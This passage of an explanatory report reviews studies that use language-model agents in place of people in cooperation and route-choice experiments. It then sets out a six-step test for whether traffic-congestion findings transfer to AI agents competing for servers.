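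### Language models as substitutes for people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) found a similar gap between totals and individuals. The study repeated a large experiment on cooperation with language models in place of people. In one version, 625 players on a grid repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their four neighbours. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and anyone else earned nothing.

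The nine models tested cooperated at very different rates. The team continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average rate was closest to people's. Its cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as people's had. On the grid, it cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people.

The individual players matched less well. The standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents, or 21 and 5 when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every round. After defecting on the fixed grid, the agents also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Making a fifth of the players choose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct this difference.

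Picking the best of nine models is a form of calibration, so the match on the grid is weaker evidence than a match on new data would be. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues consider a match on totals informative for forecasts under conditions close to the original experiment, but not enough for predicting how people would respond to an intervention, which is what most traffic models are for.

A July 2026 study, *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, gives more reason for optimism. It tests for a pattern from prospect theory, in which people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. The researchers created 3,000 GPT-5 agents, 300 for each of ten written profiles. Each agent chose between a reliable route and a variable one with the same average travel time.

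On average, 66% of agents took the reliable route when they were sure to arrive within the time limit and could only gain by being early, compared with 41% when they could only be on time or late. The theory predicts this shift, which appeared in all eight profiles that ever took the reliable route in the first situation.

The researchers then fitted the theory's formula to the agents' choices and used it to predict the choices of real people in an earlier experiment. The total squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 when they used values the earlier researchers had estimated from people.

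The comparison is a narrow basis for saying that the agents can replace a survey. It covers two routes under four assumptions about what travel time people expect. Under one of those assumptions, the agents' and the survey's predictions are both wrong by about 18 percentage points, which accounts for about 90% of the agents' total error and 80% of the survey's.

The prompts also gave each profile an attitude to risk. A video blogger who "actively embraces uncertainty" always took the variable route when there was something to gain, and a cautious retired worker never did. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many agents the researchers created with each profile. The shift between gains and losses is better evidence, because it appeared within profiles. But the agents' choices never affected each other's travel times, so the study can't show whether they would react to congestion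 as people do.

### The model as traveller or as deployed agent

A transport planner who uses language models in place of people needs the models to behave like people. The planner should compare the models with human data that was not used to write the prompts. The comparison should cover differences between individuals and how individuals respond to change, as well as the totals.

The operator of an AI service should simulate its agents with the same model version, prompts, memory, tools and retry rules as the real system, and compare the results with records of what real agents did. Giving the simulated agents human profiles or a human reluctance to change would make the simulation worse, unless the deployed agents have them too.

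| Traffic data | Equivalent for AI agents | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic counts | Requests, refusals and retries per minute | The provider of the server or tool |
| Journey times | Time from an agent's first attempt to the finished task | Whoever runs the agent |
| Travel surveys | Tasks, deadlines, budgets and instructions | The user and whoever runs the agent |
| Held-out days | Logs from weeks not used to build the simulation, including outages | Both the provider and whoever runs the agent |

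A provider can see the load from all its customers but not the requests they send to its competitors, while a company that runs agents can see their prompts and choices but not who else is in the queue. A request log also omits agents that decided to wait, just as a traffic counter misses people who stayed at home. Providers and customers could combine much of what they know without sharing any prompt text, because times, outcomes and anonymous identifiers are enough to reconstruct the queues.

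### A transfer test in six steps

The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. The first two need no model calls.

1. Match the kind of failure. Is it a social dilemma, a coordination failure or the depletion of a stock in both settings?
2. Match the capacity rule. Do delays, refusals and lost work grow with use in the same way?
3. Replace the simulated travellers with the AI agents in question and leave the rest of the game unchanged.
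4. Vary the model and the wording.
5. Mix in other agents, such as people, other models and simple programs.
6. Compare the predictions with logs from a real system.

For example, the claim that better information reduces congestion fails at the first step for social dilemmas such as Pigou's two roads. It can hold only where agents would choose better if they knew more, as in the two-server experiment. In one version of that experiment, Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna's agents missed 61% of deadlines without the note saying the failed server could recover, and 7% with it.

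The second step is to consider timing and capacity. A record of one successful request strongly affected agents' choices when the status report was two rounds old. When the report was one round old and already showed the recovery, the record's effect on the share choosing the recovered server was 46 percentage points smaller for Luna and 71 points smaller for Claude Haiku 5.5. Fresh news is therefore most useful where capacity changes faster than the regular reports are updated. The recovered server also needs enough capacity for every agent that reads the news.

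The third step is to replace the agents. On the two roads, publishing travel times harmed rule-based drivers but helped the GPT-5.4 mini agents that replaced them.

At the fourth step, even the layout of a message can change the answer. Ezaki and colleagues told Luna's agents that nine of them were competing for the two servers. With a compact status report, this information raised the share choosing the larger server from 71% to 92%, further from the best independent share of 74%. With a longer report, it lowered the share from 100% to 80%, closer to the best. A researcher who tried only one layout would have missed that the same information can help or harm.

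The fifth step requires an actual run, because averaging the behaviour of separate groups can mislead. In one case, 12 of 50 drivers read the warning and the rest read yesterday's travel times. Averaging the two groups' usual responses predicted an imbalance of 0.04, but Ezaki and colleagues measured 0.13.

This leaves the narrower claim that news of spare capacity helps agents that would not have found it themselves, provided there is room for all of them or something else spreads them out. An operator could test this by publishing the news during randomly chosen hours and withholding it during others, then comparing finished tasks, refusals and waiting times. Randomising by hour works better than randomising by customer, because customers who see the news change the queue for those who don't. The operator should also write down the simulation's prediction before looking at the logs.

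### What a game with two options can tell us

A sceptic could object that none of these games resembles a deployment, so an operator with 40 servers has no reason to care about the results. Real agents have different tasks and start at different times, and software often distributes their requests before any queue forms. Many of the experiments offer two options and immediate feedback. The prompts in the two-road game also told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the behaviour that caused the jams.

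A small game can disprove a general claim. If someone argues that capable, well-informed agents will spread themselves out, one clear case in which they don't shows that this isn't always true. In a small game, the researcher can also calculate the best possible result and measure how far the agents fell short of it. In a large deployment, it would be difficult to separate the effects of the agents' choices from those of changes in demand, faulty software and other events.

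This reply doesn't show that the numbers carry over, though. An extra half-hour on two imaginary roads can't be used to estimate the delay on 40 servers, and the variety of a real system may remove the problem altogether. But a larger system can still have the problem, since rerouted drivers in the simulated city still converged when few roads were open.

To make a test more realistic without risking a live service, an operator can run the actual agents against a mock server that replays an old log. Ezaki and colleagues suggest using such a test to compare an AI coordinator with a simple scheduler, with both assigning the same jobs using the same delayed information. If the simple scheduler finishes as many jobs on time as the AI coordinator, the operator can use it and no longer needs to predict which server each agent would have chosen.
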